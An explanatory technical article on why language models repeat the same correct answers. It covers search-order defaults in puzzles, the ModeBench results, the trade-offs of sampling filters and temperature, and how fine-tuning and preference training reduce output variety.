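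A cue can make a puzzle easier, so a model that reaches a solution with a cue might not be able to find it unaided. For half of the solutions to the six-solution puzzles, one added fact wasn't enough to single out the target, so the prompt stated two or three of the five assignments. Other results partly answer this objection. Models often moved to other solutions when the researchers changed only the order of the information, which adds no facts. They also gave new solutions when simply asked for a different one.

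Seeing its earlier answer made OLMo-3.1-32B more likely to repeat it, but didn't make other answers harder to reach. Hou and Tang left an earlier answer in the conversation and asked the model again. It became 15 to 33 points more likely to repeat that answer, while its success when cued towards the other solutions changed by less than a point.

The evidence is more mixed on more realistic planning tasks. The researchers' standard was that a model's success rate when cued to give another solution should be within 10 points of its success rate on the default. Only three of the six models clearly met it on calendar problems, and five of six did on graph colouring. Most of the measured gaps were still small, but some solutions to these tasks may really be harder for a model to find.

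### The first solution a search reaches

Hou and Tang propose that a model's answers look like the output of a search that always follows the same order and stops at the first complete solution. The order determines which item to decide next and which value to try first.

One simple search takes the people in alphabetical order. It tries Ana in slot 1. Ben can't share that slot, so he gets slot 2, and Cara gets slot 3. The first complete schedule it finds is P.

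Another search starts with whoever has the fewest options:

1. Ana has three possible slots. Ben has two (1 and 2), and so does Cara (1 and 3).
2. Ben and Cara tie, and Ben's name comes first, so the search starts with Ben and tries slot 1.
3. Cara is next. Ben has slot 1 and the rules exclude slot 2, so Cara gets slot 3.
4. Ana gets the remaining slot, 2. The first complete schedule is Q.

Neither search tries R, and both stop as soon as one schedule works. The search would have backtracked if a choice had led to a dead end. Programmers use the fewest-options rule, known as minimum remaining values, in constraint solvers because starting with the most restricted item reveals dead ends early.

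The order of the values also affects the predicted default. Suppose the prompt lists the slots as 3, 2, 1. Ben can't have slot 3, so the fewest-options search now gives him slot 2. Cara then gets slot 3 and Ana gets slot 1. The first complete schedule is now P instead of Q, even though the facts and the three solutions haven't changed.

### Testing the explanation

Hou and Tang chose the fewest-options rule by comparing eight search procedures with the models' answers to the 72 abstract puzzles. A rule chosen this way will fit the data it came from, so they wrote 48 new puzzles to test it. They fixed the predictions before running the models on four versions of each puzzle.

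The fewest-options and name-order searches predicted different solutions on about 150 of the 192 versions. On those versions, 42% to 48% of the answers from the three main models matched the fewest-options prediction, and 11% to 16% matched the name-order prediction. The gap was 26 to 45 percentage points across all six models, including the two added after Hou and Tang had developed the explanation. The fewest-options search also predicted the most frequent correct answer on 63% to 69% of all 192 versions, compared with about 21% for a random guess.

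Only 20 of the 48 new puzzles had a new structure. The other 28 had the same structure as an earlier puzzle, with the labels changed. On the 20 with a new structure, the gap was still 25 to 38 points in the four models that the researchers checked.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the models start with the item that has the fewest options or the one the prompt mentions most. In these puzzles they are the same item, because each fact that removes an option from an item also mentions it. To separate the two explanations, Hou and Tang repeated some facts in different words, which adds mentions without removing options. All four models tested favoured the item with the fewest options, by 33 to 56 points. But when a single fact such as "E4 is V1 or V5" gave an item both the fewest options and the fewest mentions, only the two gpt-oss models clearly favoured that item. OLMo-3.1-32B leaned towards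 the item with the most mentions, although the difference could be due to chance.

The part of the explanation about values has stronger support. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary words and reversed the order in which the prompt introduced them, the share of answers that matched the predicted solution changed by 38 to 42 percentage points. Reversing the order of the excluded values within the facts changed it by only 4 to 7 points. A search would produce this pattern, because it tries values in the order given but has to check every restriction wherever it appears. Reversing the lists of values in ZebraLogic puzzles shifted answers by 30 to 52 points.

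Hou and Tang also told the models which order to use, with instructions such as "consider the entities in this order". When the prompt specified orders for both items and values, the share of answers matching the solution that a search in those orders reaches first rose by 39 to 91 percentage points on the abstract puzzles. A similar instruction raised it by 27 to 80 points on ZebraLogic. These results confirm that changing the order is enough to change which correct answer a model gives, though they don't show what a model does without such an instruction.

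The models' written reasoning gives some weaker support. The researchers cut off 24 responses per model at different points and had the model complete each one 16 times. Completions ended in the original answer more often when more of the reasoning was kept. The share that did so rose by 11 to 44 percentage points around the first trial assignment, a step such as "Suppose E4 = V2". The search rule predicted that trial in 18 of 23 responses for OLMo-3.1-32B, but in only 10 of 24 for gpt-oss-20b and 13 of 24 for Qwen3-1.7B.

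Hou and Tang tested only open-weight models, but the Stanford experiment with flipped boards suggests that leading commercial models are sensitive to order too. On Minesweeper, flipping the board from top to bottom changed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers almost completely (a distance of 1.00), while flipping it from left to right changed them about half as much (0.52). Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern. Searching the board row by row from the top would produce this pattern, because a left-to-right flip keeps each cell in its original row. On Sudoku both flips had large effects, which could happen if the first usable row often contains more than one legal cell. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

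### Changing the order to vary the answer

If a model tends to report the first solution it reaches, changing the order of the options in the prompt from one request to the next should produce different solutions. In the talks puzzle, a model that always followed the fewest-options search would give Q every time. If each request instead listed the three slots in a random order, three of the six possible orders would lead to Q, two to P and one to R. Q would still be the most common answer, but every schedule would appear. Breadth, the effective number of solutions as a share of all solutions, would rise from 33% to 86%.

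Telling the model to choose at random would not change its answer if it still found Q first and stopped. A prompt that sets a random order for both the speakers and the slots would spread the answers further. If the model followed it exactly, Q and R would each come up 36% of the time and P 28%.

Hou and Tang tried both kinds of randomization. In the first, they relabelled the values and shuffled the facts for each request, then translated the answers back. This raised breadth by 28 to 43 points in all six models on the abstract puzzles, and by 13 to 31 points on ZebraLogic. In the second, they left the puzzle as it was and gave the model a random order to search in. This raised breadth by 26 to 49 points on the abstract puzzles and 11 to 44 on ZebraLogic in the five models they tested.

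For Qwen3-1.7B on the six-solution puzzles, shuffling raised breadth from 41% to 77%, equivalent to an increase from about 2.5 equally common solutions to 4.6. The share of correct answers fell only slightly, from 98.4% to 97.0%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the values, because randomizing only their labels raised breadth by 25 to 36 percentage points in the three main models.

Asking the model to choose uniformly among the solutions had almost no effect on the abstract puzzles, with changes between −3 and +2 points. Other methods were less effective or more costly:

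- Raising the temperature by 0.25 added 2 to 7 points. Raising it by 0.5 left OLMo-3.1-32B and gpt-oss-20b with almost no correct answers.
- Asking the model to list every solution and then pick one at random added 24 points for OLMo-3.1-32B and 22 for gpt-oss-20b. But it reduced Qwen3-1.7B's breadth by 10 points, and OLMo-3.1-32B's share of correct answers fell by 20.5 points.

Shuffling also did better on the abstract puzzles than Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities. On ZebraLogic, however, there was no clear difference between the methods for the two gpt-oss models.

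Variety mostly increased without a loss of accuracy. The researchers decided in advance to accept a fall in accuracy of up to 3 points on the abstract puzzles and 5 on ZebraLogic. In 21 of 22 tests, variety rose and any loss of accuracy stayed within the limit. The original standard also counted a large rise in accuracy as a failure for some tests, so only 19 would have passed under it.

Hou and Tang ran the ZebraLogic experiment twice. In the first run, a faulty prompt told the models to start "from House n", where n was the number of the last house, and the program that read the answers rejected many correct ones because of their layout. Scored by that program, two of the models seemed to lose tens of points of accuracy when given a search order. Hou and Tang fixed both problems before the second run. A change in how a model writes its answer can easily look like a change in how well it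 solves the problem.

Shuffling did not remove the defaults entirely. On ZebraLogic, the three main models still gave their favourite solution 11 to 13 points more often than the search rules predicted. Hou and Tang kept the house numbers, the wording of the clues and the names the same in every version, so a preference for certain names or positions could explain the remaining difference.

A user could apply the same idea by shuffling the options in a prompt before asking again. If the shuffling changes the labels, the user has to convert each answer back to the original labels. Telling the model to use a random search order avoids that step but made responses to ZebraLogic puzzles 14% to 72% longer. Both methods make the answers harder to reproduce.

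### Calendars, colourings and trips

The researchers also tested three planning tasks from public benchmarks and found that each has its own default order. In the calendar problems, they removed the sentence asking for the earliest available time, so that any valid slot was correct. Five of the six models still favoured the earliest slot. Qwen3-1.7B also had a default, but it chose the earliest slot 23 points less often than chance.

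Shuffling the participants, their busy periods and the days didn't make the answers more varied in any model. Hou and Tang suggest that shuffling helps only when the default order comes from the text. That is consistent with this result, since nine o'clock comes before ten however a prompt lists them, but they didn't test it. Giving the model a random order in which to try the candidate times increased breadth by 14 to 53 points, but accuracy fell by about 5 to 10 points in four of the six models. For gpt-oss-20b, asking for a random choice worked better.

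On graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, the two gpt-oss models tended to start with the point that had the fewest colours still available. The other four models showed no clear preference between that rule and starting with the point that had the most neighbours. Shuffling the graph made all six models' answers more varied, but for two of the models the researchers couldn't rule out that it lowered accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

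Only three models could do the trip-planning task well enough to test. The fewest-options rule did not predict their default itinerary, but the order of city names in the prompt clearly affected it. When two cities have direct flights in both directions, the original prompts name first the city that comes earlier in the benchmark's solution. The models were 10 to 12 points more likely to give the benchmark's itinerary with this order than with a random one. If only one reference answer is accepted, this would be scored as better planning, when the models may just be following the order of the words.

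### How much the search rules account for

Hou and Tang estimated how much of each model's behaviour the search rules could explain. They treated its answers to the abstract puzzles as a mixture of eight search procedures and random choice with equal odds for each solution, and found the proportions that fit best. The search procedures made up 52% to 80% of the mixture in the five models they fitted. The rest looked like random choice, which could explain about half of the answers from two of the main models.

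The rules also describe only the answers, which a model might reach without following the rules. Its written reasoning need not reflect how it computes the answer. The researchers could not properly test models without written reasoning, because the share of correct answers then fell by 57 to 86 points. With less reasoning, the defaults remained, and the advantage of the fewest-options rule over name order ranged from 9 points in Qwen3-1.7B to 44 in gpt-oss-120b.

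Some of the statistical decisions changed after the results were in. Sixteen tests went from failing to passing, four because of the revised accuracy rule and twelve because the researchers corrected errors in their analysis code. These changes matter little for the main findings, because the effects of reordering are large and appear in nearly every model. They matter more for narrower claims, such as how closely models' success on other solutions, when cued, matches their success on the default.

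Hou and Tang tested the explanation only on open-weight models and on puzzles with two to six solutions each, not on tasks with many valid answers, such as writing code. The explanation also applies only when the prompt gives the model options or constraints to search through. "Name a tree" gives neither, so a fewest-options rule or the order of values in the prompt can't explain why models answer "oak" 95% of the time.

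## Why asking again recovers few other answers

Someone who gets "oak" from a model and wants a different tree can send the request again. Each request is a new random draw, so any tree with a probability above zero will come up eventually, but it may take many requests. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing within 100 requests, while one with a probability of 0.01% has a 1% chance. ModeBench, which d'Aliberti and colleagues released in October 2026, shows how many different solutions repeated requests find on problems where a program can tell the solutions apart.

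### Five domains and one checker

ModeBench has five kinds of problem, called domains, and its checker uses a different rule in each to tell solutions apart. The last column of the table gives the average number of solutions the researchers had on file per problem at the easiest level.

| Domain | Task | Two correct answers are the same solution if | Known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that neighbouring points differ | Every point has the same colour | 6.3 |
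| Countdown | Reach a target number from given numbers | The calculations match in standard form | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The functions return the same divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Pick steps from a menu to solve an equation | The equation passes through the same stages | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients and amounts that meet dietary rules | The ingredients are the same | 18.2 |

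One MathIR problem is to solve x/2 − 9 = −1. A solver can add 9 and then double, or double and then add 18. Both routes give x = 16, but they count as two solutions. One Python problem asks for a divisor of each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, excluding 1 and the number itself. There are four choices for 18 and two for each of the others, so 32 combinations are correct.

Each domain has five difficulty levels with 128 test problems each. Harder levels have more missing colours, more numbers to combine or tighter constraints, but the rule for telling solutions apart stays the same. The researchers set level 3 to be about as hard for a model with 3 billion parameters as level 1 is for a model with half a billion. They tested commercial models on levels 1 to 3, which are therefore easy for those models, so wrong answers hardly affect the results.

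### From eight requests to 512

The seven leading models each answered 1,920 problems eight times. The 99.1% accuracy reported earlier seems to be the share of problems that a model solved at least once in eight tries, leaving out Python, where one provider's system refused most requests. The average pairwise diversity of 0.232 is equivalent to about 1.3 equally common solutions per problem. On a slightly different selection of problems, Claude Opus 5 varied least, with an effective number of 1.17 solutions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro varied most, with 1.47. All seven models varied less at level 3 than at level 1.

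On the level 3 graphs, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.16 distinct colourings in eight tries. Two of its correct colourings of the same graph were identical 95% of the time, compared with about 19% if it had chosen evenly.

To test whether eight tries were too few, the researchers sent GPT-5.6 Sol 32 problems from each domain and level 512 times each, almost 246,000 requests in total. For four of the domains, they report how many distinct solutions turned up on average:

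| Domain | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2.53 | 2.63 | 1.72 | About 6 at level 1 |
| Python factors | 3.75 | 1.44 | 1.34 | 222, 336 and 355 |
| MathIR | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 | At least 5 |
| PantryPlan | 4.9 to 6.9 across levels | | | 16 to 17 |

The last 256 requests added 0.14 to 0.27 colourings per graph, so each request had only about a one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 chance of producing a new colouring. On the harder MathIR problems, the second half of the requests added almost nothing. The exception was PantryPlan, where the last 256 requests still found 0.6 to 0.7 new solutions per problem.

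In Python, GPT-5.6 Sol found less than 2% of the known solutions, but that figure depends heavily on the counting rule. The researchers also tried a coarser rule that treats a divisor and its partner, such as 2 and 9 for 18, as the same choice, which reduces the 32 solutions to the example above to two. The colouring and MathIR results don't have this problem, because those tasks have only a handful of known solutions each and the model still missed most of them.

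Some of the repetition comes from the standard MathIR prompt, which includes guidance on the order of operations. Without that guidance, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained about 0.87 more distinct solutions per problem at levels 2 and 3. Under the standard prompt, 512 requests had found about one solution in total, so removing the guidance did more than hundreds of extra requests. GPT-5.4 also produced more distinct solutions without it, while the result for Grok 4.3 was inconclusive.

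### Good options scattered through the ranking

Banayeeanzade and colleagues (May 2026) offer an explanation based on the probabilities a model assigns to each token. It also covers requests such as "name a tree", where the prompt gives no options to search through. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 nearly always answered "Valparaíso, Chile" or one of a few other cities when asked for a random city.

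They call a token valid at a given step if at least one correct answer can still follow from it. A model is order-calibrated if it gives every valid token a higher probability than every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if it gives each token a probability proportional to the number of correct answers that can follow from it. In the subset-sum puzzle, a shape-calibrated model would start with 8 three times in five. Shape calibration is stricter, because a model can rank the tokens correctly and still put nearly all the probability on the top-ranked one.

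The researchers tested how Qwen3.5-35B ranks valid and invalid next tokens when it writes short stories. They stopped the model partway through a story, forced it to continue with each of many candidate tokens, and let it finish each version. The same model, with its reasoning mode on, then scored the stories, and a token counted as valid if its story scored at least 9 out of 10. After the opening word "In", the top-ranked token led to a story set in 2045, which scored 10. The token at rank 201 led to a good story about "Obsidian City", but the token at rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded". The token at rank 10,002 led to a story set in "Eco-Station 42", which scored 10.

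Scoring errors make the ranking look more mixed than it is. The judging model agreed with human labels on only 81% of 100 test cases, and random errors at that rate would make some valid tokens look invalid even in a perfectly ordered ranking. Errors are unlikely to explain the good continuations at ranks beyond 10,000, though, because the examples are plainly readable English.

The shape of the next-token distribution is a separate problem. Researchers found that in three models, probability drops steeply over the first few ranks and then declines slowly over tens of thousands of tokens. Each token in this long tail is very unlikely, but together they can hold a lot of probability, and many of them are invalid.

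### What the sampling settings can and cannot do

This hypothetical step has both problems. It has five valid tokens with two invalid ones mixed in, followed by a tail of 1,000 invalid tokens.

| Rank | Token | Valid | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | 0.70 |
| 2 | B | Yes | 0.15 |
| 3 | C | Yes | 0.05 |
| 4 | X | No | 0.03 |
| 5 | D | Yes | 0.02 |
| 6 | Y | No | 0.015 |
| 7 | E | Yes | 0.01 |
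| 8 to 1,007 | 1,000 others | No | 0.025 in total |

Without any adjustment, 93% of draws are valid, and A makes up 75% of those. Three common filters discard the less likely tokens before the draw:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 3, every draw is valid, but D and E can never appear. Raising k to 7 brings them back, along with X and Y.
- Top-p, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines it, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9 it keeps A, B and C. With p = 0.95 it adds D, but X comes too.
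- Min-p, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.05, the floor is 0.035 and only A, B and C survive. With 0.02, the floor is 0.014, which lets in D, X and Y but still excludes E.

The filters go down the same ranking and differ only in where they stop, so none of them can keep D and drop X. They also don't even out the probabilities of the tokens they keep. After top-k with k = 3, A makes up 78% of valid draws, slightly more than before.

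Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of all tokens, including invalid ones. At a temperature of 1.5, A's share of the valid draws falls from 75% to 59%, but only 57% of all draws are valid. At 2, A's share falls to 50%, but only 24% of draws are valid. Each of the 1,000 tail tokens still has a probability below 0.1% at that temperature, but together they make up 72% of the total.

Using a filter and a high temperature together works better. With k = 3 and a very high temperature, A, B and C each come up a third of the time and no draw is invalid. But D and E never come up, and raising k to 7 to include them makes two draws in seven invalid. The same setting also applies to the whole answer. If the next step has only one valid token, k = 3 lets in two invalid ones, and at a very high temperature the model picks an invalid token two thirds of the time.

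Min-p's developers presented it as a way to get more variety without losing quality. A reanalysis of their human ratings, discussed earlier, found no such benefit. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the developers' second human study also showed no advantage over the standard filters.

### How small losses multiply

A filter that loses a few good options at one step may seem harmless, but an answer has many steps. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show that the losses multiply. At step t, let α_t be the average share of the kept tokens that are valid, and β_t the average share of the remaining correct answers that the filter leaves reachable. If the model draws evenly from the tokens it keeps, then over d steps:

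probability that the whole answer is valid = α₁ × α₂ × … × α_d

share of correct answers still reachable = β₁ × β₂ × … × β_d

If a filter keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the correct answers remain reachable. Repeated requests cannot produce the other 89%.

A looser filter would keep more answers, but it would also let in more errors, and the theorem limits how much this can help. Suppose that at m steps any filter precise enough to keep errors low must lose a fixed share of the correct answers. If the whole answer has to be valid with probability at least 1 − δ, then

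share of correct answers still reachable ≤ (1 − δ)^(−C) × e^(−cm)

where C and c are positive constants. Accepting more errors raises the first factor by a fixed amount, however long the answer is, while the second factor shrinks exponentially with the number of difficult steps.

For example, suppose that at each of ten steps a filter must lose a fifth of the correct answers unless more than 10% of the tokens it lets through are invalid. If a user accepts errors in a fifth of the answers, the filter can be that loose at two steps at most, because three loose steps would leave fewer than 0.9³, or 73%, of the answers valid. The other eight steps each lose a fifth of the correct answers, so at most 0.8⁸, or 17%, remain reachable, compared with 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, if the filter is strict at all ten steps.

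A second theorem concerns the shape of the probability distribution, and it applies even if a model ranks every valid token above every invalid one. It assumes that probability falls by the same factor from each rank to the next. Suppose an answer has ten steps with two valid tokens at each, so that 1,024 answers are correct. For 99% of the draws at a step to be valid, each token must be ten times as likely as the next. Among valid draws, the two tokens then come up 91% and 9% of the time. About 90% of whole answers are valid, but their variety, measured by the exponential of the entropy, is equivalent to only 21 equally common answers out of 1,024. Raising the temperature until each token is only twice as likely as the next makes the choices more even, but a quarter of the draws at every step are then invalid, and only 6% of whole answers are valid.

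Both results depend on how many steps in an answer involve a real choice. Once a model has written the first part of "Valparaíso", the rest follows almost automatically, so those steps don't reduce variety. The researchers measured the order problem over only three consecutive tokens. The trade-off got worse with each token, but three tokens are weak evidence for what happens over a page of text.

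### Tests where every valid answer is known

The researchers used tasks for which they could list every valid answer and calculate its exact probability, so they did not have to rely on a judging model. They asked models for a random US state, and for two, three or four random digits. A harder version of the digits task also set a condition on the sum of the digits.

In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a few digit sequences were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature made the rare sequences more likely, but the total probability of invalid answers grew faster. The trade-off became sharper as the sequences got longer, in line with the second theorem.

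The next test used an ideal cutoff, set by how many tokens were valid at each step but not by which ones. On the state task, this cutoff gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct perfect validity and variety. The model therefore ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary filters fell short because they did not cut off the list where the valid tokens ended. In the sum-constrained task, even the ideal cutoff lost variety, so invalid digits must have ranked above valid ones. That makes sense because whether a digit is valid there depends on arithmetic with the earlier digits.

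For open-ended writing, the researchers compared the standard filters with an ideal filter, which kept only tokens the judging model had accepted, on the first two tokens of each answer. The average distance between embeddings was 0.40 with the ideal filter, against 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. The spread between runs was 0.12 to 0.15, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The researchers also seem to have sampled evenly from the tokens the ideal filter kept. If so, some of its advantage came from correcting the shape of the distribution as well as the order of the tokens.

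Across nine model sizes from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first. When the researchers required 80% of the kept tokens to be valid, only a small share of the correct continuations remained at any size, and that share didn't rise steadily with size. Each result averages only three prompts and positions, so noise could hide a modest benefit from size.

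The theorems describe tokens, but ModeBench counts solutions, and a reasoning model can write many different chains of thought that all end in the same colouring. When d'Aliberti and colleagues turned reasoning off in five commercial models, all five solved fewer problems. Pairwise diversity rose from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 for Kimi K3, but it fell for both OpenAI models and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8. So reasoning before answering does not consistently cause the repetition.

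### Raising the temperature of commercial models

The trade-off also appears in commercial models, though its size varies. With reasoning off, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's temperature from 0 to 2 lowered the share of correct answers from 62% to 56%, but raised the average number of distinct solutions in eight tries from 0.67 to 1.15. Part of that gain came from solving more problems at least once, 79% instead of 66%. The higher temperature would help someone who can check eight answers and keep the good ones, but someone who reads only one would be more likely to get a wrong answer.

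Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 did not clearly help two other models. Grok 4.3's accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, and its number of distinct solutions hardly changed. Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 97% to 21% because 696 of its 960 responses hit the length limit. A temperature that works for one model may not work for another.

### Mixing models

Different models often have different defaults, so two models can cover more solutions than one. D'Aliberti and colleagues compared four answers from each of two commercial models with eight answers from either model alone. For all 21 possible pairs, the combined answers contained more distinct solutions than the two models averaged alone, by 0.12 to 0.27 per problem.

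That comparison overstates the benefit of mixing models, because a user who knows which model is more varied could ask only that one. Only 10 of the 21 pairs gave more variety than both of their members. Shared default answers limit the gain, and Hou and Tang found them in every pair of the six open models they tested. Liu and colleagues found that choosing two models for each question could give more variety than choosing the best one, but that using more than two did not add variety when the total number of answers stayed the same.

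The accuracy of a mixture is the average of its members' accuracies, weighted by how many answers each contributes. Splitting requests evenly between a model that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time gives 89.5% accuracy. The loss in accuracy is small for leading models on easy ModeBench levels, where nearly all of them answer correctly.

*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) collected 12 chains of reasoning for each of 1,619 questions, either all from one model or three from each of four models. With the mixture, at least one of the 12 chains reached the correct answer on 93.6% of questions, compared with 83.4% to 87.0% with a single model. But the mixture had fewer correct chains on average than Gemma or Phi-4 alone. Mixing models therefore helps when there is a way to recognise correct answers, and can hurt when an answer is picked at random.

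Having a single model reason in different languages works on a similar principle. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that combining answers from reasoning in several languages gave more variety than reasoning only in English, on both benchmarks tested. The mixture often matched the best single language, so a user doesn't have to find out which language is best.

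Adding random noise inside the model is less promising on its own. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two small fine-tuned models write stories, each time slightly altering the numbers that represent certain special tokens in the prompt. For the Llama model on one set of story prompts, the variety score rose from 29.6 to 36.3, but the quality score fell from 41.7 to 35.2 out of 100. Quality fell by at least 3 points in all four combinations of model and benchmark.

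Repeating an identical request draws another answer from the same distribution, and on most ModeBench problems a few solutions have nearly all the probability. Mixing models or languages changes the distribution. So does changing the order of the prompt, which added more variety than temperature did in Hou and Tang's puzzles.

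## What example answers and human preferences do to variety

Base models usually give more varied answers than the assistants built from them. Two kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training, could explain the difference. Either can narrow a model's answers even if every example is correct and every judge is careful. How much each one narrows them seems to depend largely on the data.

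### One example answer per prompt

During SFT, the loss for an example answer y to a prompt x is −log p(y | x), and training changes the model to lower the average loss. If the data pair the subset-sum puzzle only with {22, 40}, the average loss on that puzzle is lowest when the model gives {22, 40} a probability of 1. If the data include each of the five subsets once, it is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.2.

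Fine-tuning data usually contain one answer per prompt. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, call this a lottery because the model sees only one of the correct answers to each prompt. This doesn't have to reduce variety, because a model learns from all its examples together. Thousands of similar puzzles, each with a randomly chosen correct answer, would teach it to vary its answers. But the answers are rarely chosen at random. Developers often generate them with another model, called a teacher, which has default solutions of its own.

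According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced an overused story pattern, involving a lighthouse and the name Elias, to 3,053 example stories in one open model's post-training data.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found signs of the same copying on a larger scale. They asked base models and their assistant versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location and genre, and the researchers used the entropy of the labels to measure variety. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger assistants wrote less varied ones.

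Their explanation is that larger models copy the fine-tuning data more closely. In their own training runs, the models that fitted the data best produced the least varied output, and adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further. They also trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 simple stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model's stories were less varied when the data covered fewer topics.

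### When the examples are varied

If SFT copies the variety of its examples, varied examples should make a model's answers more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, using answers written by people. They measured the probability that two answers to the same prompt match, Σ_c q_c², which is the reciprocal of the effective number of solutions. The model's probability divided by the probability for people is above 1 when the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and below 1 when it repeats itself less.

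They also proved a limit on how far the two figures can differ:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Here C is the probability of a match, p is the target distribution and q is the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far q is from p, and it falls as SFT fits the target better. In the puzzle, an even spread gives C(p) = 0.2. If the divergence is 0.01, C(q) is at most 0.3, so the model's effective number of solutions is at least 3.3.

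The main experiment used three large opinion surveys and four small models. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B, which had started closest to the human level, reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before the ratio fell again.

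In a second experiment, the models were fine-tuned on people's solutions to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level. The measure of variety included every program with valid syntax, whether or not it solved the problem, so some of the Qwen models' initial variety may have come from wrong answers.

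Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data reduced variety, while Skobelev and colleagues found that it usually brought variety closer to the human level. The results are compatible because supervised fine-tuning copied the variety of its data in both cases. The first group used a standard collection of assistant-style answers, and the second used answers from thousands of different people. A model that matches people still won't spread its answers evenly, because people have favourite answers too.

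Another approach is to keep several answers to each prompt. Amin and colleagues show when this is worth the cost. With N prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the training loss, meaning how much it depends on which examples the developer happened to collect, is

V_x / N + V_y|x / (N × K)

V_x is how much the average loss differs between prompts, and V_y|x is how much the loss differs between answers to the same prompt. Extra answers shrink only the second term. For a fixed budget, the best number of answers per prompt is

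K* = √[(V_y|x / V_x) × (C_p / C_r)]

where C_p is the cost of a prompt and C_r the cost of an answer. If a prompt costs ten times as much as an answer, K* is 3.3 for a set of competitive programming problems and 1.1 for a set of dialogues.

Adding a second, randomly chosen answer lowered the loss on unseen answers by 10.1% for the programming problems and by 1.3% to 2.6% for three other data sets. Choosing the answers that a reward model scored highest produced outputs with higher rewards but the least variety. If one type of answer tends to get the top scores, choosing from a larger pool makes it more likely that all the chosen answers are of that type.

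Some of the gain may come from having more examples. Amin and colleagues also trained a model on four paraphrases of each prompt, with either four different answers or four near-identical ones. The loss was 1.691 with one prompt and one answer, 1.616 with the different answers and 1.630 with the near-identical ones. The near-identical answers gave about four fifths of the improvement that the different answers did. The loss doesn't measure the number of distinct solutions, so these results are only indirect evidence about variety.

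Springer and colleagues also changed pretraining, putting short tags, such as a topic or location, before each passage of text. The fine-tuning examples had tags too, but fine-tuning didn't train the model to predict them, so the way it chose tags stayed close to what it had learned in pretraining. When it answers a prompt, the model first writes some tags and then an answer that fits them.

For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this removed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and ordinary SFT. Based on the paper's figures, it removed 73% at 0.6 billion parameters and 56% at 1 billion, so 85% was the best of three results. Average accuracy on standard tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained without tags lost more than half of the gain, so developers can't get the full benefit by adding tags to an existing model.

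### Why raters might prefer typical answers

Early research on lost variety concentrated on preference training. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, made summaries less varied, but they found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following. Later studies reached different conclusions about which training stage was responsible. Some attributed the loss to direct preference optimization (DPO), while a 2025 study of reasoning tasks attributed it to supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

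Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preference data themselves cause a loss of variety. (They are a different group from the makers of *NoveltyBench*.) Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a rater who sees two equally good answers may choose the more typical one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model, π_ref:

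r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The reward r that raters' choices imply is the answer's real value, r_true, plus a bonus for being typical. The weight α sets the size of the bonus, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Preference training raises the average reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the base model. The best possible result is a model with

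π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model names an oak 50% of the time, a maple 30% and a pine 20%. With γ = 2, oak rises to 66% and pine falls to 11%. With γ = 6, oak reaches 95% and pine falls to 0.4%. This narrowing happens even if the training algorithm works perfectly and no rater prefers a worse answer.

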